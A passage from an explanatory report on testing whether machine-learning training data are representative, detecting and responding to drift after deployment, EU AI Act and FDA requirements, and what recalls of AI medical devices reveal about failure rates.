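Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires nearly 700 cases in each group. If a developer reports no significant difference between two groups of 50, that is almost no evidence that the model works equally well for both. The formula is only a rough approximation for groups this small, and a better method gives a range of about 4% to 21% for the true error rate.

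Some error rates depend on only part of a group. If 10% of 1,000 patients have a disease, the miss rate (the proportion of sick patients the model misses) is based on just 100 people. A miss rate of 10% then has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Auditors can collect extra test cases from small groups, as long as they weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall score. They should also choose the groups in advance to limit false positives. If a model works equally well for everyone, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Even a large test can miss gaps between groups that nobody thought to compare. Amsterdam, for example, tested its welfare model by nationality but did not notice that reweighting had widened a gap between parents and people without children.

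### Why random splits flatter a model

Malicious programs often belong to *families* of closely related software. If the data are split at random, the training set will probably contain relatives of most malware in the test set. A deployed detector must also classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained.

Kan and colleagues measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They tested Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs as Drebin. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. In the tests split by date, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018.

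| Split | Malware in training data | Malware in test data | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| By date | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| By date | 90% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| By date | 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Kan and colleagues consider 10% a realistic share of malware, based on estimates between 6% and 16%. With that share in both datasets, splitting by date instead of at random reduced the score of the malware detector Drebin from 0.85 to 0.47. When the test set included apps from before as well as after the training period, the score was 0.64. A detector trained on one member of an old malware family can easily detect others in that family, so catching past malware is weak evidence that it will catch future malware.

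Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.47 arises because the random split gave the detectors training apps from all five years, while the split by date gave them apps from only one. A security company would also normally retrain its detector within four years. The 0.47 is therefore probably too low for a well-maintained detector, but the 0.85 depends on training data from the future, which no detector in use can have.

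The share of malware in the test data affects the proportion of a detector's alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms are correct. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so over 99% are correct. The same detector's F1 score rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

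Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

1. All the training data must be older than all the test data.
2. Malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or a detector may learn to recognise an app's age.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in use.

Such faults are common in published research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences and found at least some sampling bias in 90% of them. In 73%, they found at least some use of information that would not be available in practice. They chose the papers by hand to cover many topics, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole field. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) describes one consequence, which is that careful studies disagree about which type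 of algorithm detects network intrusions best. Le concludes that the simplest explanation is that the studies tested the algorithms differently.

A test on later data should match how the organisation will use the model. If the organisation plans to retrain every three months, it can train on all the data up to a certain date, test on the next three months, then move the date forward and repeat. This shows how quickly the model has lost accuracy in the past, but it can't predict a sudden change such as a new law.

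The model also needs testing at other sites, and the number of sites matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a model's error rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A test at one hospital then estimates the average error rate across all hospitals with a margin of error of about 8 points, however many patients it includes. Testing at four randomly chosen hospitals would halve that margin. Even a good average across those four doesn't guarantee good performance at a fifth, so a hospital adopting the model should test it on its own patients.

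### Datasheets

Many audit findings are useful to later users of the data, who may have a different purpose. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet*, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet covers why people created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses it suits. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest adding questions about representativeness.

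Dataset documentation is often incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had descriptions with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The owners of popular datasets have more reason to write full descriptions, so this difference doesn't show that good documentation attracts users.

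A complete datasheet can also be wrong. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard criticised as unsupported one datasheet's claim that a set of Wikipedia questions represented all possible questions of its kind. Arp and colleagues found that authors discussed only 22% of the faults in their research papers, and some did not explain how they had split their data. These findings concern the quality of documentation and don't show whether datasheets lead to better models. Testing that would require comparing similar projects with and without datasheets.

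### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this audit compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Under the amended law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validating and testing a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. An introductory passage of the Act, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, extends these standards to labels.

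Article 10 also requires developers to set out their assumptions about what the data measure, look for harmful biases and identify gaps. The data must suit the place and circumstances of use, as far as the purpose requires. Several datasets can meet the requirements together even if none does so alone. Article 10 doesn't specifically require a test on later data or at another site, so a developer could comply and still rely on a random split of its data for testing.

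The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it unchanged without showing that its data were representative.

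The law doesn't define "sufficiently representative", and the technical standards meant to help developers comply are late. A company that follows an official *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only such standard published for high-risk systems concerned quality management. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, DIN, a planned standard called prEN 18284 will define ways to measure representativeness.

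International standards only partly fill the gap. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) lists measures of data quality and explains how to report them. The companion document on managing data quality, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), does not define detailed methods or metrics. For now, developers have to choose their own measures and acceptable limits and justify them by the system's purpose.

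The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It asks manufacturers to explain how their training and test data represent the device's intended patients, and to report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it because they need the agency's permission to sell many of these devices.

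### Traits that nobody measured

Critics of such requirements can object that nobody can prove a dataset is representative, because it may differ from the population in ways nobody measured. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard agree that showing a dataset is unrepresentative is easier than showing it is representative. Matching a dataset to the population on known characteristics doesn't guarantee that it matches on others. For example, some polls matched voters on demographics but still had too few Trump supporters.

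The objection is correct about proof, but a test can be useful without it. A random sample of the target population protects against unmeasured differences, apart from chance, if auditors can obtain the outcome for everyone in it. Where that is impossible, they can calculate how much an unmeasured trait could matter. Suppose a share $a$ of test cases and a share $b$ of cases in use have the trait, and the model's error rate is $e_1$ for people with it and $e_0$ for everyone else. If those error rates stay the same in use, the overall error rate changes by

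$$(b-a)(e_1-e_0).$$

For example, 10% of test patients might speak the hospital's language poorly, compared with 30% of patients after deployment. If the model's error rate is 25% for them and 10% for other patients, the overall error rate rises by 3 points, from 11.5% to 14.5%. The same change in the mix of patients would add 10 points only if the two error rates differed by 50 points, and auditors can judge whether a gap that large is plausible. The calculation covers only the overall error rate, though, and a patient who speaks the language poorly would still face an error rate of 25%.

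The law restricts the collection of data on some traits, such as ethnicity, religion and health, so developers may be unable to check whether a model makes more errors for some groups than others. They need this data even when the model doesn't use the trait. Amsterdam, for example, left nationality out of its welfare model but still needed it to test for bias.

European law now allows some exceptions. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, not share them with anyone else, record why they were needed, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk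 systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems, but did not oblige them to look for bias.

It is unclear how strict these conditions are in practice. Davenport (2025) explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the European standards group he led was not writing a standard for the original version of this permission, because the permission was optional and the group lacked the expertise to define terms such as "strictly necessary".

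Auditors can also ask volunteers to provide sensitive information for a test, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the police face search. Volunteers may differ from the people the system is later used on, so the error rates in the test may not exactly match those in use. But the test can reveal a large gap in error rates between groups without requiring the organisation to record the ethnicity of everyone it serves.

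## Detecting drift after deployment

An audit covers the data as they were before launch. After launch, an organisation can monitor its model's inputs, outputs and errors. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but a change in them doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. A higher error rate does, but the organisation can't measure it until the outcomes are known, which can take years for a loan.

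### Watching inputs

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the mix of cases in a reference period, usually the training data, with the mix in a recent period. Analysts first divide an input into categories, or into bands if it is a number such as age. If $p$ is a category's share of the reference cases and $q$ is its share of the recent ones, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum (p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

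The index is 0 if every share is the same in both periods, and every difference makes it larger. A common rule of thumb is to treat a value above 0.25 as an alarm.

In the earlier example with young and old people, 90% of the training cases were young, but only half of the people in use were. The index is

$$0.4\times\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+(-0.4)\times\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.24+0.64=0.88,$$

which is more than three times the alarm level. But if the model is wrong about 10% of young people and 10% of old people, its overall error rate is 10% with either mix, and the alarm signals no harm. With the earlier example's error rates of 5% and 20%, the same change in the mix nearly doubles the overall error rate. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the mix stays at 90/10 while the error rate among old people rises from 20% to 30%, the model gets worse and the index stays at 0.

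The index also depends on the number of cases. With ten bands and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average value of about $9/n$ for $n$ recent cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0009 for 10,000, so in a small clinic chance will often push the index above a fixed alarm level of 0.25.

*Two-sample tests* calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference between the training data and recent data as large as the observed one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of the training patients and 45% of recent patients are under 50, the gap at age 50 is 15 percentage points. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares many inputs at once by measuring whether cases resemble others from their own period more than they resemble cases from the other period.

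With enough data, these tests detect differences too small to matter. If each period has a million cases and the share of women rises from 50% to 50.2%, the change is statistically significant, although the PSI is only 0.00002. A company that tests 100 inputs every day at the 5% level can also expect about five false alarms a day.

Auditors use a *domain classifier* before deployment to tell training cases from cases in the planned setting. They can use one after deployment to tell training cases from recent ones. Counting missing and late inputs can also help, since these became more common as Kopanitsa's clinical systems lost calibration.

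### Watching outputs

A model may have hundreds of inputs but only one output, so its average prediction, or the share of cases it flags, is easier to monitor than its inputs. Changes in inputs that the model ignores do not affect its output, so they cause no alarms.

Under label shift, outputs can even reveal how common the outcome has become. Suppose a model flags a proportion $t$ of people with a disease and a proportion $u$ of everyone else. If it flags a proportion $a$ of all patients, the disease rate is

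$$\frac{a-u}{t-u}.$$

With $t=80\%$ and $u=20\%$, a rise in flags from 26% to 38% means that the disease rate has gone from 10% to 30%.

The calculation is wrong if the shift is of another kind. At the second hospital, for example, the thyroid-cancer model predicted much higher risks, although the disease was no more common there.

### Watching errors

When outcomes are available, a *sequential detector* can check the model's errors as they arrive. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, sets out a simple one. It follows a number $s_t$, such as the model's average loss on day $t$, in four steps:

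1. Update a running mean, $\mu_t=(1-\alpha)\mu_{t-1}+\alpha s_t$.
2. Update a running variance, $v_t=(1-\alpha)v_{t-1}+\alpha(s_t-\mu_t)^2$.
3. Calculate how unusual the day was, $z_t=(s_t-\mu_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$.
4. Raise an alarm if $z_t$ is above 2.

Shikhman sets $\alpha$ to about 0.014, so that a day's weight halves after 50 days. Suppose the running mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.02. If today's loss is 0.36, the mean rises to 0.301 and the standard deviation to 0.021. $z_t$ is then 2.8, which triggers an alarm.

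This detector works best for sudden changes. If the daily loss follows a bell curve and the model isn't getting worse, the detector gives a false alarm on about 2.3% of days, or about once every six weeks. If the loss rises by the same small amount every day, the running mean and variance rise too. The alarm rate then reaches about 4% at most, so a model could deteriorate for months with hardly any more alarms than usual.

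Comparing errors with a fixed standard avoids this problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called DDM that compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far. Another detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ significantly.

No detector of this kind can react before the labels arrive. Sadeghian and colleagues calculated how long a full response takes when each label comes 800 cases late. Gathering enough labelled data from after the change takes 2,690 cases, and testing the retrained model in two stages takes another 3,700, partly because each stage has to wait for its own labels. The new model is fully in place only after about 6,390 cases. In data from an electricity market, a detector found a new change roughly every 1,700 cases, so the new model would always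 have been out of date by the time it was in place.

Some labels, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, never arrive at all.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, they can be used to estimate its accuracy before the true outcomes are known. Suppose a model gives 600 patients a 5% risk of a disease and another 400 a 30% risk, and so predicts that none of them has it. It should be wrong for 30 patients in the first group and 120 in the second, which makes its expected accuracy 85%. If the next thousand patients are 200 at 5% and 800 at 30%, its expected accuracy falls to 75%.

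According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024), such estimates are possible only if the model is still calibrated on the new data, or if the change is pure covariate shift or pure label shift, so that importance weighting works.

Concept shift can cause any method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs to fail. Suppose the true risk among the 800 patients has risen from 30% to 45%, with no change in their recorded inputs. The model's accuracy is now 63%, but its inputs and outputs are the same as if the risk were still 30%. The method must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

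Assuming calibration is also risky because calibration often fails in a new setting, as it did for the thyroid-cancer model. Labeling a small random sample is a useful check. If the hospital tested 200 randomly chosen new patients, its estimate of the model's accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 63% from 75%.

### Retraining when the inputs change

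Shikhman tested whether changes in inputs are a good signal for retraining. Instead of the loss, the sequential detector monitored the *relative entropy* between recent inputs and those from the last retraining, and each alarm triggered retraining. (The PSI is the sum of two relative entropies, one in each direction.) Shikhman compared the results with those of a model retrained at every step, usually daily. The score was the log loss, which is lower for better predictions and equals 0.693 for a forecast that always gives 50%.

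| Data | Loss, retrained every step | Loss, retrained on input alarms | Retrainings, as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| US stock market | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heart recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On the first three datasets, retraining only when an input alarm went off did about as well as constant retraining, with a small fraction of the effort. On the heart recordings, its loss was two and a half times as high. Shikhman argues that normal and abnormal heartbeats changed in appearance in ways that mattered for the prediction, and that large differences between patients and recording conditions hid these changes from the input measure.

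The successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Both stock-market models did worse than a constant 50% forecast, so the close match there means little. In the three real datasets, the alarm also went off about as often as it would on random noise. The experiment did not compare the alarm with a fixed schedule that retrained the model the same number of times, so the timing of the alarms may have contributed nothing. The heart recordings are better evidence because they show that an input alarm can fail badly when a model does need frequent retraining.

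### The seven-hospital study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested monitoring on a much larger scale, using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. A neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers simulated deployment by training the network on records up to 2018 and testing it on later ones, so no doctor used the predictions.

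The researchers first tested monitoring methods on artificial shifts. The method that detected them best applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. On the real records, it detected shifts between age groups and between types of hospital, as well as a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test.

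Detection also depended on the length of the period examined. The method detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier records, but with a moving 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Some of the shifts were clearly harmful. The changes in blood testing lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases by 0.12. Others had mixed effects. Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones lowered its AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the move raised the AUROC by 0.07 but made another measure of performance much worse.

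Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. They report that this raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is almost certainly wrong. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing. But the paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model in five groups of diagnoses, and its test data came from 2019 and 2020. Other changes to training in the same study improved the AUROC by 0.04 or 0.05, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

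The study is therefore some evidence that updating helped, but it gives no usable estimate of how much. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings for updating, such as how many days of data to use, using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the benefit. A hospital that had to choose these settings in advance would probably gain less.

### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining may be unavoidable if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but doesn't help if a sensor is broken. In that case, the organisation should replace the sensor.

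Recalibration is enough if the model still ranks cases well, and it needs fewer recent labels than retraining does. Alerting a person makes sense when the evidence is unclear or labels are scarce, but the model keeps making predictions while that person investigates. Rolling back to the previous version helps if a recent update caused the problem, but if the world has changed, that version is likely to be out of date too.

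Withdrawing the model is the safest choice if its errors do serious harm and nobody can fix them soon. The drawbacks of withdrawal depend on what replaces the model. When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases.

### What the responses cost

Retraining is worthwhile if the errors it prevents before the data next change would have cost more than the retraining. Suppose retraining costs as much as 200 errors and lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points. It pays for itself after 10,000 cases. If the data change again after 5,000, it will have prevented only about 100 errors and recovered half its cost.

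Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for responding to drift, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a default-prediction model on loans from before 2010, then followed it for nine years under each policy. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration.

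| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Act on drift and poor performance | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

Yearly recalibration improved calibration almost as much as yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost, but it couldn't improve the ranking of borrowers. The last policy was to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice. The single retraining raised AUROC about three-fifths as much as retraining every year.

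Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the last policy's performance varied least from year to year, but the difference from yearly retraining was small and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the policy's alarm levels using the same nine years, which makes it look better than if they had set the levels in advance. However, its cost should arguably be 7 instead of 12. The higher figure makes sense only if it includes the model's first training, which was not counted for the "no action" policy.

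The study also assumes that the lender knows how each year's loans turned out before it decides what to do next. Many loans run for several years, so a real lender would have to recalibrate and retrain with incomplete data on outcomes.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more elaborate policy on 13 sequences of data, eight real and five with artificial changes. The policy retrains a model only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has clearly fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person. A retrained model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, and the policy rolls it back if it does worse than the old one. They scored the policy by the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every action.

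When one retraining counted as no worse than a single error, simpler policies that retrained often scored best on every sequence, with a tie on one. The elaborate policy beat regular retraining, retraining at every alarm and never retraining on only four sequences, and only when a retraining counted as a certain number of errors. On data about forest types, that range was 146 to 1,706 errors. Retraining more often was better below that range, and never retraining was better above it. The other three of these four sequences contained artificial changes.

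The trial stage usually did more harm than good. When penalties were lowest, removing the trial and the option to roll back improved the score on 11 of the 13 sequences, because the trial had rejected many retrained models that would have been better than the old ones. Even when the researchers subtly corrupted the inputs, the situation rollback is meant for, the policy with rollback scored about 302,000 correct predictions after subtracting penalties, compared with 327,000 for retraining at every alarm.

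The score counts every error equally, but one disastrous update to a medical system could outweigh many small improvements, so these results don't mean that hospitals should skip trials. Twelve of the 13 sequences also came from only five original datasets, and the learning algorithm sometimes mattered more than the policy. The experiment does show that a trial has a drawback, because people keep using a worse model while it runs.

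A program can also learn when to retrain a model. V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained one to do this for a model that predicts flight delays. Compared with a fixed schedule, it cut the time spent on updates by 88% and raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would have scored 0.30. The flight-delay model was too poor for us to learn much about good timing from the comparison.

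### How retraining can import new bias

Retraining replaces old data with new data that may have other faults. If a broken data feed caused the drift alarm, the retrained model learns from the faulty data.

A model's success can also distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain symptom would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags these patients to doctors, and early treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases, so the new records show a rate of only 10%. A model retrained on these records would rate patients with the symptom as fairly low-risk. If doctors then stopped treating them early, the rate would return to 40%.

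Retraining on new data can also help one group at the expense of another. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on more and more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily declined. They also found that training for too long on recent data made the model lose older patterns. A short window of recent cases may contain very few people from a small group, so the lost patterns could easily be the ones the model needs to make accurate predictions for that group.

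An organisation should therefore test every retrained model on each important group before using it, as it would test a new model. The test needs labels that the old model has not influenced. Otherwise the retrained model in the hospital example would appear perfectly calibrated.

### What organisations do in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor their models. It found that organisations often use drift in inputs and predictions as a substitute for accuracy because they don't have labels. Methods for monitoring performance and drift were more mature than those for monitoring fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

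*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources about systems in real use. Software now does most of the data collection, problem detection and alerting, but people still do much of the work of deciding what to monitor, finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a response. Most monitoring concentrates on the model, and no source covered the whole system from incoming data to final decisions. This makes it harder to trace a bad prediction to a fault in the data feed.

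There is little evidence on how well monitoring works. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests outside live use, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. Websites for monitoring tools made up 39 of the review's 94 sources, so the impression that automation is widespread comes partly from companies describing their own products. The reviews cover only organisations that someone has written about, so they can't show what proportion of all organisations monitor their models.

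An alert is useful only if somebody has the job of acting on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that drift was a common problem among its interviewees. One participant described a model that performed very well for one group of patients but failed when tried on others.

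## How often deployed models fail for these reasons

Few organisations publish what their monitoring finds, so nobody can look up how many deployed models have failed because of unrepresentative data, drift or bad labels. The percentages in circulation come from simulations, product recalls and tests at other hospitals. A true failure rate would need four things:

1. A list of the models in use, including the ones that work. Twenty failures would be a rate of 20% among a hundred models and 0.2% among ten thousand.
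2. A definition of failure, since losing one point of accuracy is very different from harming a patient.
3. Follow-up that lasts long enough for failures to appear.
4. A known cause, because a programming mistake or a flat battery can also make a product fail.

Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems meets more of these conditions than most, but four systems in one organisation can't give a rate.

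### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The widely repeated claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which simulated deployment with historical data. The study paired four common types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) with each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 pairs. Fifteen datasets recorded flight delays at American airports, 11 recorded share prices, four recorded patients' waits at outpatient clinics, and two recorded the weather in Basel.

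In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date $t_0$ and tested it on data from $d$ days later. They then divided its mean squared error (MSE) by the error it had when new:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(d)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+d)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at the start, and 2 means its squared error has doubled. After 20,000 simulations, the study reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs (116 or 117).

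None of these models was a deployed product, and the paper doesn't specify how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. Elsewhere in the analysis, Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate while $E_{\text{rel}}$ is below 2, but they don't connect this limit to the 91%. Their examples of "gradual degradation" include two models whose errors they describe as virtually unchanged for several years. If those two count towards the 91%, the figure includes models that most users would call stable.

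The 128 pairs are also far from independent. Flight delays and share prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so one bad winter or one long rise in the stock market could affect dozens of pairs at once. Nobody retrained the models as they aged, which makes degradation look more common than it would be in a well-maintained system. On the other hand, the study excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, which sometimes occur in real deployments.

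Vela and colleagues also argue that "ageing" is different from drift. They point out that they trained models at random dates, that the data contained no abrupt changes, and that two models could perform very differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate.

These observations don't establish a separate cause. A model $f$ that nobody retrains is a fixed function, and its average error at time $t$ is

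$$R_t=\mathbb{E}_{P_t}\,\ell\big(f(X),Y\big).$$

Only the distribution $P_t$ depends on time, so if the error rises by more than chance would explain, the distribution must have changed, which is drift. Choosing training dates at random doesn't remove drift, because every simulated model was still tested on data from after its training period. Checking the outcome for abrupt changes also doesn't rule out gradual ones, or changes in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome.

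The same drift can harm one model but not another, depending on how each makes predictions. Suppose a share costs between \$50 and \$100 during the training year and later rises to \$150. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict more than \$100 and is wrong by at least \$50. A linear regression that has learned to predict a price close to today's predicts about \$150.

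Vela and colleagues compared models trained on different three-month periods and found that a patient's age and sex could raise the predicted waiting time, lower it or make no difference, depending on the period. This suggests that the data changed or that three months of data give noisy estimates, but a model already in use would have stayed the same.

The practical advice still holds despite these objections. The damage depends on the model as well as on the drift, so developers can't tell when to retrain from a measure of drift alone, and they should test the particular model they plan to use on later data. The 11 or 12 pairs without degradation show that some models stay accurate for years without maintenance.

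### Recalls of medical devices

Data on American medical devices come closer to providing a failure rate, because the FDA publishes both a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, in which manufacturers remove a product from use or correct a fault in it. Three studies have matched the list to the database: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data from the last of these, so those two papers share a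 single count.

| Study | Devices authorised up to | Recalls counted up to | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2023 | November 2024 | 40 of 691 (5.8%) |
| Ren and colleagues | August 2024 | August 2024 | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | August 2024 | November 2024 | 60 of 950 (6.3%) |

The counts differ partly because the studies followed devices for different lengths of time. Lin's group gave every device at least 15 months in which a recall could happen, while Ren's data include devices authorised only days before the count ended. Lee's group counted for three months longer than Ren's and started with 47 more devices. Those differences seem too small to explain why Lee's group found 17 more devices with recalls, so the two groups probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

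Lee and colleagues also adjusted for how long each device had been on the market, and estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year of authorisation, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The five-year figure is a better guide to long-term risk than the raw 6.3%, which includes new devices that have had little time to be recalled.

The study also found that 43% of AI device recalls came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices are new. Any recall of a device authorised in 2024 had to come early to fall within the study period.

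There are many more recalls than devices because one device can be recalled many times. Lee's 60 devices had 182 recalls, and one device on Lin's list had 27.

Few of these recalls look like data problems. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of their 40 devices. The faults include low battery life, a cracking probe handle, a missing warning on a label, images that appeared the wrong way round, and grease that left marks on head scans. The example that most resembles a failing model is a device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment, but the entry doesn't give the cause of the low sensitivity.

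Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors. A wrong reading can be a failure of prediction caused by unrepresentative training data, but it can also come from a programming mistake, a faulty part or a bad batch of chemicals. The categories follow the cause that the manufacturer gave, and a manufacturer can report "software error" without investigating whether the model suited the patients it was used on.

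In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 29 of 239 products that combine software with a physical device (12.1%), compared with 14 of 664 products that consist only of software (2.1%). The software-only rate is more relevant to machine learning, though it includes ordinary programming faults. It may also miss some failing models, because a company can repair software with an update that it doesn't label a recall.

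### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It doesn't require a prospective test on patients. If data problems cause many recalls, devices that were never tested on patients should be recalled more often.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren's raw figures show a similar pattern. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't mention one, compared with 2.6% of those that had one.

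After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the difference was much smaller. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, because they count an 80% probability of a higher rate as evidence.

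Hardware may explain part of the gap between the two results, because Ren's analysis adjusted for whether a product included a physical device and Lee's did not. If products with hardware are less likely to report a clinical study, Lee's figure partly measures the risk from hardware. Ren's statistical method also shrinks weak associations towards zero, so Ren's estimate may be too low.

In Lee's analysis, recalls were more strongly associated with the type of company than with clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more scanners and have more customers to notice faults. The link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but these studies can't show that better tests would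 have prevented the recalls.

### What the public records leave out

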